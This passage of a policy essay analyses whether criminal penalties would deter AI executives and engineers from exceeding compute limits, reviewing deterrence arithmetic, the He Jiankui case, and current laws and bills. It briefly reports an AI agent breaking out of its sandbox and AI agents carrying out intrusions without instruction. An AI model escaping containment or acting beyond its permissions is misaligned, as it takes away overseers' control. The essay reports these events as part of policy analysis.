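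*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024), a theoretical paper, argues that tougher liability for executives doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result also depends on how much control executives have over workers. Executives can refuse to fund a training run that needs thousands of chips for months, which gives them more control over it than they have over the operation of every crane. The disappointing results in Korea are therefore weak evidence against personal liability for breaking a compute limit.

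### One grave violation and many small ones

Small breaches, such as late reports or careless estimates of compute, resemble most of what researchers have studied. They would be common, so managers would learn how often inspectors catch people, and the regulator could see which measures worked. The pooled studies support a mixture of measures for these breaches. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend combining consistent inspections with cooperation or education, and their results do not suggest that prison is needed.

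A secret training run far above the limit is more like price-fixing, because senior people would plan it, conceal it and expect to profit. But a cartel may last for years, which gives the authorities many chances to find it. If they had a 15% chance each year of finding an ongoing offence, they would catch 62% of six-year cartels (1 − 0.85⁶) but only about 5% of four-month training runs. They might still find the model or its records later, but by then the developer would have what it wanted. The threat of prison could therefore deter price-fixing well and still do little to deter a single illegal run, unless inspectors could find it much faster.

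Average effects are also less useful when one breach is enough to do the damage. If ten developers are tempted to exceed the limit, and the threat of prison independently stops each one with 90% probability, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The same 90% deterrence rate would be an excellent result for ordinary offences.

If a government introduced prison terms and then saw no grave breaches for five years, it would also have little reason to credit the prison terms. If each of the ten had a 2% chance of a grave breach every year without any threat of prison, there would still be a 36% chance of five years without one. For this kind of violation, it would be safer to treat prison as a supplement to controls that can stop a training run before it finishes, such as chip tracking and inspections while it is under way.

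## Whether prison would deter executives who believe they are racing for civilizational stakes

The earlier calculations assumed an executive who weighs prison against money, but some people who run AI companies describe much larger stakes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the essay, Amodei also wants legislation to slow development, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and doesn't threaten to break any law.

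But another executive could start from the same premise and conclude that obeying a compute limit is too dangerous. If a worse actor will otherwise be first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), everyone could lose their freedom or their lives. A few years in prison would seem minor by comparison, and the executive might even feel obliged to break the limit. Fear of disgrace would not deter them if the people whose opinion they valued admired them for breaking it. Legal threats would then lose much of their deterrent effect, because the manager surveys suggested that they work largely through moral judgments and the opinions of others.

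### The executive's calculation

Suppose the law sets a 20-year prison sentence, and the executive expects a 50% chance of conviction. The expected prison time is 10 years. The table shows how this figure shrinks as the executive adds three hopeful beliefs, each of which applies only if the ones above it turn out to be wrong. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| What the executive believes | Expected prison time |
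|---|---|
| The law works as written | 10 years |
| There is a 60% chance that the run succeeds and nobody dares to prosecute the winner | 4 years |
| Otherwise, there is a 50% chance of a pardon | 2 years |
| Otherwise, there is a 50% chance that the executive's own government protects them | 1 year |

Suppose also that the executive has 40 years left to live and would spend all of them in prison to be certain of preventing a catastrophe. Breaking the limit is then worthwhile to them if

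reduction in the chance of catastrophe × 40 years > expected prison time.

If the expected prison time were 10 years, an executive could justify going ahead only by believing that the training run would make the catastrophe at least 25 percentage points less likely, which is a lot to believe about one run. If it were one year, 2.5 points would be enough, and a confident founder could easily believe that.

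A more devoted executive might accept 40 years in prison to achieve a one-point reduction. If they expected the run to achieve a larger reduction, even certain life imprisonment would not deter them. This is Coffee's deterrence trap again, because a person cannot lose more than the rest of their life.

### Offenders with a cause

Research on politically motivated crime gives the objection some support. In 2009 the criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte published a study of six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation, was followed by a significant fall in the risk of new attacks. Overall, the results fit a backlash better than deterrence. William Pridemore and Joshua Freilich compared American states in 2007 and found neither effect. Abortion clinics reported about as many crimes against them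 in states with laws specifically protecting them as in states without.

Neither study closely matches the case of an AI company. The British measures included internment without trial, which angered many people who had committed no crime. Attacking a clinic was already a crime in every American state, so the special laws added little to the existing threat of punishment. An executive also has more to lose than most militants, and can lobby openly against a limit they think dangerous. Still, the studies are a reason not to assume that penalties that deter price-fixing will also deter executives who believe civilization is at stake.

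### He Jiankui

The case of the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui is a closer comparison, because his offence was a secret technical project that other scientists thought nobody should attempt yet. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited at the embryo stage to try to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). One colleague received two years and the other a suspended sentence of 18 months.

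The court said the motive was "personal fame and gain", and China Daily reports its finding that He Jiankui began the project after learning that the technology might be profitable. All three defendants pleaded guilty, but this account comes from a state that the affair had embarrassed. He Jiankui had presented the work as a way to help families affected by HIV. The motives may well have been mixed, as an AI founder's probably would be.

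He Jiankui hid his project to avoid being stopped. Investigators quoted in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* said he raised his own funds, recruited privately, and used forged ethics documents and forged blood tests. Yet he then announced the project on YouTube, which he would hardly have done if he had expected prison. He Jiankui may have assumed, like the executive in the table, that success would bring forgiveness, and the Communist Party's newspaper did at first hail the result as a historic breakthrough.

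The case is weaker evidence on whether a clear threat of prison would have worked, because the threat was unclear. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* notes that, even after the births, there was much speculation about whether the government would bring criminal charges at all. It also quotes Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, who called the sentences "definitely a deterrent to similar misconduct in China". Wei gave that opinion soon after the verdict and had no way to count the people deterred. Of the ten authors listed on an unpublished manuscript about the experiment, only the three defendants had faced any penalty by then.

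Chinese ministries also banned the three from working with human reproductive technology and from applying for research funds. Wei thought it unlikely that any Chinese university or institute would employ He Jiankui as a researcher again. But after leaving prison in April 2022, He Jiankui announced a new gene-therapy laboratory in Beijing that November, and in 2023 he became head of a genetic medicine institute at a private university in Wuhan. An ambitious person might conclude from this record that prison would interrupt their career without ending it.

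### The other people a training run needs

Even if nothing deters the founder, a founder cannot carry out a large training run alone. Suppose the run needs N people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each refuses with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that the run goes ahead is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

| Chance that each person refuses | Run goes ahead with 20 people | Run goes ahead with 5 people |
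|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 95% |
| 5% | 36% | 77% |
| 10% | 12% | 59% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 3% |

If the run needs all 20 people, and each has a 3.4% chance of refusing, it has only about an even chance of going ahead. The threat of prison could therefore stop the run by frightening only a few of the staff. If it raised the refusal rate from 5% to 10%, the chance that the run went ahead would fall by two-thirds. By the earlier calculations, salaried engineers are also easier to deter than founders.

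The weak point is the assumption that team members decide independently. Colleagues talk to each other, and people often join a company because they share its beliefs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the team accepts the founder's case for racing. If it does, each member has a 1% chance of refusing, and if it doesn't, each has a 19% chance. The average refusal rate is still 10%, but the run now goes ahead 42% of the time instead of 12%. A founder who picked only believers for a secret project could raise that chance further.

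Acting together can also make people braver. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter on military uses of AI that urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Some signatories might never have objected alone. Organised objection raises the average refusal rate, which may matter more than the loss of independence.

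The company could also replace people who refuse. If it finds a willing substitute 80% of the time, a 10% refusal rate effectively falls to 2%, and a run that needs 20 people has a 67% chance of going ahead. But the people it replaces still know about the plan. If half of those who refuse also tell the authorities, each of the original 20 has a 5% chance of reporting the run, and there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

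However, a founder may not need to persuade everyone. The South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court found He Jiankui had fabricated information so that doctors would implant edited embryos without knowing they were edited. An AI developer could likewise tell its data-centre staff that one illegal run was several legal ones. Only people who know the total can refuse because of it, and there may be far fewer than 20 of them.

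AI could further reduce the number of people a run needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If software does the work of 15 of the 20 people, a 10% refusal rate stops only 41% of runs instead of 88%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, which would give a regulator some idea of how many people could still stop a run by refusing. A legislature could keep that number up by requiring several named people to approve any large run.

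### Binding the rivals too

A limit that binds rivals can weaken an executive's belief that someone worse will get there first. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 60% chance that a dangerous rival will exceed the limit and cause a catastrophe, and that getting there first would halve that chance. If they would serve 40 years in prison to prevent the catastrophe for certain, they would accept up to 12 years for this reduction of 30 percentage points. That is more than the 10 expected years in the original example, so they go ahead. If inspections cut the chance that the rival cheats to 10%, getting there first reduces the risk by only five points. The executive would accept only two years for that, so the threat of prison deters them.

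The threat of prison would still not deter an executive who had convinced themselves that their expected sentence was only one year. For the law to deter executives, they would therefore have to believe both that it restrains their rivals and that winning would not earn them a pardon.

An agreement among American companies would not reassure an executive whose main fear is China. In his September essay, Amodei calls for coordination among companies in democratic countries and, separately, between the United States and authoritarian governments. He warns that compliance would be hard to verify. An executive who suspects that a foreign rival is cheating still has the same motive to race.

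A universal limit removes the defensive reason to cheat, which is the fear that rivals will go further first, but it also makes cheating more rewarding for anyone who wants to control the technology themselves. If everyone else stops at 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that secretly goes further may gain a lead it could never have won in an open race.

### Stopping the project by arrest

An arrest can stop a project whatever the people running it believe. Chinese authorities suspended He Jiankui's research three days after he announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A second woman was already pregnant, so the intervention came too late for all three children. But his detention ended a project that had recruited eight couples, along with a business he had discussed that would sell gene editing to wealthy foreigners.

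The possibility of arrest may also deter a believer more than the prison sentence itself, because they cannot steer the future from a cell and an unfinished training run achieves nothing. Suppose an executive would accept 12 years in prison to complete a run. If there is a 50% chance that inspectors will stop it before the model is finished, the run is worth only six years to the executive, and an expected sentence of 10 years is enough to deter it.

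Arresting the founder works only if the authorities act during the training run, which may last just a few months. After that, the model's parameters can be copied, and an arrest does not delete them. The founder's colleagues might also carry on without the founder. The police would need to seize the chips and the saved parameters as well as arrest the suspects.

### What AI leaders and staff have said

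In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. They want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind.

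If the executives who support the proposal are sincere, they would like a way out of the race and might welcome a law that bound everyone. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Support for a limit without a penalty is weak evidence of how someone would behave if breaking the limit could mean prison.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write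 code. Developers could game a limit based on perplexity, and would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. A determined executive might therefore get most of what they wanted without committing a crime. Perplexity also suits criminal law less well than compute does, because an engineer can calculate a training run's compute in advance but can only forecast its perplexity.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives a reason to be wary when executives say they favour slowing down. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September plan to slow down, but Karpf notes that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to go public. An executive whose company is ahead can favour a slowdown for commercial as well as sincere reasons, and may stop favouring it if the company falls behind.

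Companies' decisions to delay their own work are better evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had broken out of its sandbox. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and each company chose when to stop and when to resume. These decisions show that people who talk about civilizational stakes will sometimes accept a delay, but not what they would do if a law imposed the delay and a rival seemed about to overtake them.

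Employees' views matter for the refusal rate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones. Some also fear that executives will choose profits over safety. If they are right, those executives are more like the price-fixers than the believers, and prison is more likely to deter them.

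Worried employees might refuse to work on an illegal run, but most of the evidence so far is of what they say. In July, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Signing the letter was legal, and it was also safe for Anthropic's staff because Amodei had signed it too, so it was a much easier test than refusing an order from him would be.

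## What current AI laws, bills and draft treaties would do to individuals

The main laws on frontier AI in Europe, California and New York impose fines on companies but no prison terms. Prison terms for AI developers' staff appear mostly in bills that no legislature has passed. Criminal laws written without AI in mind can already apply to some of what an executive or engineer might do.

### Laws that fine companies

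The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and manage the risks, but it may continue training. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, so the Commission could in principle fine someone who released a model on their own, but it cannot use this power to fine an employee for the employer's breach.

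California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue.

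EU countries can add their own crimes. In September 2025, Italy's parliament authorised its government to make it a crime to endanger lives or national security by intentionally or negligently omitting security measures when producing AI systems.

### General crimes that could reach a developer's staff

US prosecutors could already charge someone at an AI developer under ordinary federal criminal law. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

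| Crime | What the prosecutor must prove about the accused's mind | Example | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement to a federal agency | Knowledge and wilfulness | An executive tells an agency that a run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, knowing that it took 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 years |
| Destroying or falsifying records | Knowledge, and intent to obstruct a federal investigation | An engineer deletes training logs before investigators arrive | 20 years |
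| Securities fraud | Intent to defraud, or wilfulness | A founder tells investors that a model passed safety tests it had failed | 20 or 25 years, depending on the statute |
| Computer intrusion | Usually, intentional access without permission | An engineer directs an AI agent to break into a rival's servers | Usually 1 to 10 years for a first offence |

These crimes cover lying, hiding evidence and breaking in, but not training a model. As long as no federal law limits compute, an executive who truthfully reports a run of any size has committed no offence. The crime of lying applies only to matters within federal jurisdiction, so it would usually not cover a lie to California's regulator. Computer intrusion requires a person who meant to get in, so it is hard to apply to cases like the July 2026 intrusions, in which AI agents acted without anyone telling them to.

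### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules.

The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar released at the announcement covered systems that could "match or exceed" people at many kinds of mental work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced bill covers a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

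The change matters because the first version might have outlawed a product already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the company's president thought it could qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks, which is enough to meet the first definition but not the second.

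The pause is the closest thing in the bill to a compute limit. It would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, so it would apply to the opening section's run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but not to the smaller run of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

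According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties would apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause. People could get up to 20 years in prison, although Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes that as the maximum "in some cases". A company could face the "corporate death penalty", under which, MeriTalk explains, it would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

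A third prohibition is much broader than the other two. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The six include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

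Some current models probably have at least one of these traits. In a press release quoted by Reason, the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court would go by the bill's text, not the press release, and might decide that automating research means doing all of it without people, but nobody could be sure of that in advance.

Read literally, the ban on possession would also cover a student who downloaded an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy) that could deceive people. The ban on funding could cover the developer's investors. If nearly everyone in the industry were already breaking the law, the risk of prison would depend on whom prosecutors chose to charge, and an engineer could not avoid that risk by turning down one unusual project. That would weaken the bill as a deterrent against the worst projects.

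Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A chief executive who had written publicly that AI was speeding up the company's AI research would find it hard to deny knowing of the risk that the company's next model would have the first trait. Executives might therefore say less in public about what their models can do, which would leave regulators less informed.

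### What supporters and critics say about it

Sanders argues that companies that admit they are losing control of their technology should not make it more advanced. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also presents the bill as a way to hold developers to their own commitments. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its technology advanced beyond the company's ability to operate it safely. Some of the companies' employees support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

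Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for a US AI agency since 2023, opposes the bill. Responding to the first summary, Marcus (2026) objects in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a permanent, unilateral ban would leave the United States behind and that the bill's sponsors are naive about how hard AI is to benchmark. The benchmarking objection is especially serious in a criminal case, because a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system beat people in most domains, and the defence could call experts who preferred a different list of domains.

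Marcus would rather let developers build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Prosecutors would also find this rule easier to enforce, because they would have to prove only that the developer trained a covered system without approval, not how intelligent the system was. The charter requirement in the Sanders-Casar bill would work much the same way.

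The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Roll Call reports that others, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would start immediately.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the outgoing, Republican-controlled Congress. It lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract some Republicans. The original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would first have to define it.

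### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Sanders-Casar bill's maximum sentence of 20 years is shorter than the 25-year minimum that the Atomic Energy Act sets for knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authority. The Act's maximum is life. The sponsors' summary nevertheless describes the bill's maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

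Lesser nuclear crimes carry lighter penalties. Wilfully producing nuclear material without a licence carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. A separate statute sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, which may be the source of the sponsors' figure. Sentences can be far below these maximums. In 2017 a court sentenced the engineer Allen Ho to two years in prison. He had recruited American experts to help a Chinese state-owned company produce nuclear material without US permission.

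The comparison is also inexact because these nuclear offences require knowledge or wilfulness, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would require only recklessness. A physicist working on a bomb would almost certainly know it, but an engineer may not know whether the next model will be able to automate AI research.

### The Sobel bill

Five days after the American announcement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Individuals could be imprisoned for life under the draft. The details below come from that draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

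Under the draft, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage the UK's security by neutralising or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human ability. The draft sets no compute limit, so a training run would not be a crime simply because of its size, but suppliers of computing power would have to keep registers of their customers.

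The main offence is developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development, intentionally or with "reckless disregard". A person could be reckless if they "failed to give due consideration to that risk" and a reasonable person with the same expertise would have considered it. This would cover people who never thought about the risk, so it is closer to negligence than to the usual meaning of recklessness. English law already allows life imprisonment for gross negligence manslaughter, but that offence requires a death.

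Two presumptions would help the prosecutor. The court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if a developer's new model were much better at one of the "precursor skills" that the draft requires ministers to list, such as hacking without human direction. If the developer had also skipped a relevant precaution that the regulations required, that alone would establish reckless disregard unless there was evidence to the contrary. Both presumptions raise the expected penalty by making conviction more likely, but they also make it easier to convict someone who did not foresee the danger.

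The draft would also criminalise much of what AI companies do openly. Facilitating superintelligence includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill, and good intentions are no defence. An engineer who trained a model to break into computers on its own, in order to find security holes before criminals did, could therefore commit the main offence. Intentionally working to automate AI research to a substantial extent would be a separate offence, also with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

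Anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it. An individual has a defence only by showing that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not. An electrician who wired the data centre without knowing its purpose would still have to satisfy a court that they had taken those steps. A junior role would not be a defence in itself, but the judge would have to consider it when sentencing, along with any precautions the offender took and any cooperation with the authorities.

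A convicted company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order the forfeiture and, normally, the destruction of the model's parameters, the training data and the hardware. If the police had found every copy, destruction would stop a founder's colleagues from carrying on with the model, which arresting the founder alone would not do.

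Giving the authorities false information or ignoring an order to suspend work carries at most two years in prison. Someone already facing life in prison for developing superintelligence would therefore have little to lose by lying about it. To encourage honesty, the draft requires ministers to write rules on self-reporting and whistleblower protection within six months.

Sobel told parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Sobel has also joined more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI, though not all of them necessarily support life sentences. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, private members' bills, which MPs introduce without the government's sponsorship, very rarely become law. The government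 won't back this bill, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but ministers are exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

### Other bills that reach individuals

US Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would ban AI trade and research collaboration with China. Wilful violators would face the penalties in US export-control law, which CoinGeek gives as up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. CoinGeek noted that downloading the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could in theory lead to a long sentence. The wilfulness requirement would protect users who did not know the download was unlawful.

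A Tennessee bill filed in December 2025 proposed making it a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or to act as an emotional companion. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, published a model bill that combined federal permits for the most capable systems with civil and criminal penalties. Congress did not take it up.

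The next table compares the main proposals with the Atomic Energy Act.

| Law or proposal | Act | Mental state | Maximum for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Taking part in developing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | Life (minimum 25 years) |
| Hawley bill | AI trade or research with China | Wilfulness | 20 years |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system, or breaking the pause | Recklessness is enough | 20 years |
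| Sobel bill (ControlAI's draft), main offence | Developing superintelligence or facilitating it | Intention, or failing to consider the risk | Life |
| Sobel bill (ControlAI's draft), research offence | Working to automate AI research | Intention | Life |

ControlAI's draft carries the heaviest sentence of these texts and requires the least proof of what the accused knew. One defense is that a single mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible. But a jury may hesitate to convict a careless engineer who could go to prison for life, which would make punishment less certain than the draft suggests.

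### Draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, has much lower limits than any of these bills. The institute is a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and later rounds of training on an existing model above 10²³. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and submit to monitoring. By the six-operations rule, a model with 100 billion parameters could train on at most

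10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² tokens,

or about 1.7 trillion, compared with the 20 trillion in the opening section's example.

The draft sets no prison terms for individuals, so punishing them would be up to each member country.

A treaty can make individuals criminally liable through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does. It requires every member state to pass criminal laws that forbid people under its jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids states to do, but it lets each state set the sentences. Britain set a maximum of life imprisonment. The United States allows any term of years, or life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone dies.

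Congress copied much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad language into American law. Federal prosecutors then used that law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle, car and letterbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on the thumb, and Bond was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault. If a legislature copied an AI treaty's ban on dangerous research straight into its criminal code, prosecutors could similarly charge a graduate student whose work the ban was not meant to cover.

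## Writing the offence: the mental state required and the officer held responsible

A legislature can avoid the overreach in the Bond case by defining the forbidden act narrowly, which is easy for a compute limit because the limit is a number. It is harder to decide what the accused must have known and which people in the company the offence should cover.

### What the prosecutor should have to prove

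A wilfulness standard protects an engineer who misreads a rule about counting restarted runs, but it also protects anyone far from the work. A chief executive who approves a chip budget and reads a monthly summary may leave little evidence of having known the compute total or the rule, so prosecutors may convict only engineers.

A recklessness standard covers an executive who heard a warning and went ahead. But it still depends on what the executive was aware of, so executives have a reason to discourage written warnings. A negligence standard removes that incentive, because the prosecutor only has to show what a reasonable executive would have noticed. The objection is that prison is a harsh punishment for inattention. Strict liability is the simplest to apply, since the court only compares the run's total with the limit, but it would also convict an executive whose staff had lied to them.

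Requiring a harder-to-prove mental state weakens deterrence. Suppose inspectors detect 30% of breaches, and prosecutors can convict the executive in 20% of detected cases if they must prove wilfulness and in 50% if they must prove recklessness. A four-year sentence for recklessness then gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6 expected years in prison per breach. A wilfulness offence would need a ten-year sentence to match that (0.3 × 0.2 × 10). Since the certainty of punishment seems to deter more than its severity, the four-year version would probably work better, but it would also imprison some people who didn't know they were breaking the law.

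### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American food and drug law has come closest to strict liability for managers. The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were mislabelled or adulterated. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case database, he had no personal connection with the shipments and had only told staff in general terms to fill doctors' orders.

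The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, who received 60 days' probation and a $500 fine on each of three counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It held that the offence covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction, even if they did not know anything was wrong. The majority reasoned that managers can at least find out what they are shipping, while the public is helpless. But it thought it "too treacherous" to say which employees have a responsible share, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy objected that guilt is personal and that Congress had never mentioned corporate officers. A modern drafter can meet the second objection by expressly including corporate officers in the statute.

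*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a company too big for its president to supervise directly. Acme Markets had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to its president, John Park, about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in 1971 and some remaining rodent activity there in 1972. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

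The Supreme Court upheld this conviction too, by six votes to three. It said officers have a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all to set up systems that prevent them. The prosecution must show that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had that power.

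The defence is narrow. The Court remarked that a president who could not control daily conditions in 874 shops might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. The head of an AI developer would find it even harder to plead powerlessness, because the company can afford only a few training runs near the limit each year. In 1948 the Senate voted to soften the rule by punishing only wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the amendment.

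Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison, but Jack and Peter DeCoster received prison sentences, which the Eighth Circuit upheld in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Inspectors found rodents in the barns and manure piled to the rafters, and investigators learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed an official. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The government accepted that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

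On appeal, the DeCosters argued that imprisoning people for a subordinate's violation, when they had no guilty mind themselves, breached the constitutional guarantee of due process. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported them. According to the lead opinion, the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, which the trial judge had found negligent. Under the opinion's reasoning, due process allows a crime without a guilty mind if the penalty is relatively small and the conviction doesn't gravely damage the offender's reputation, and three months in prison for a misdemeanour met both conditions.

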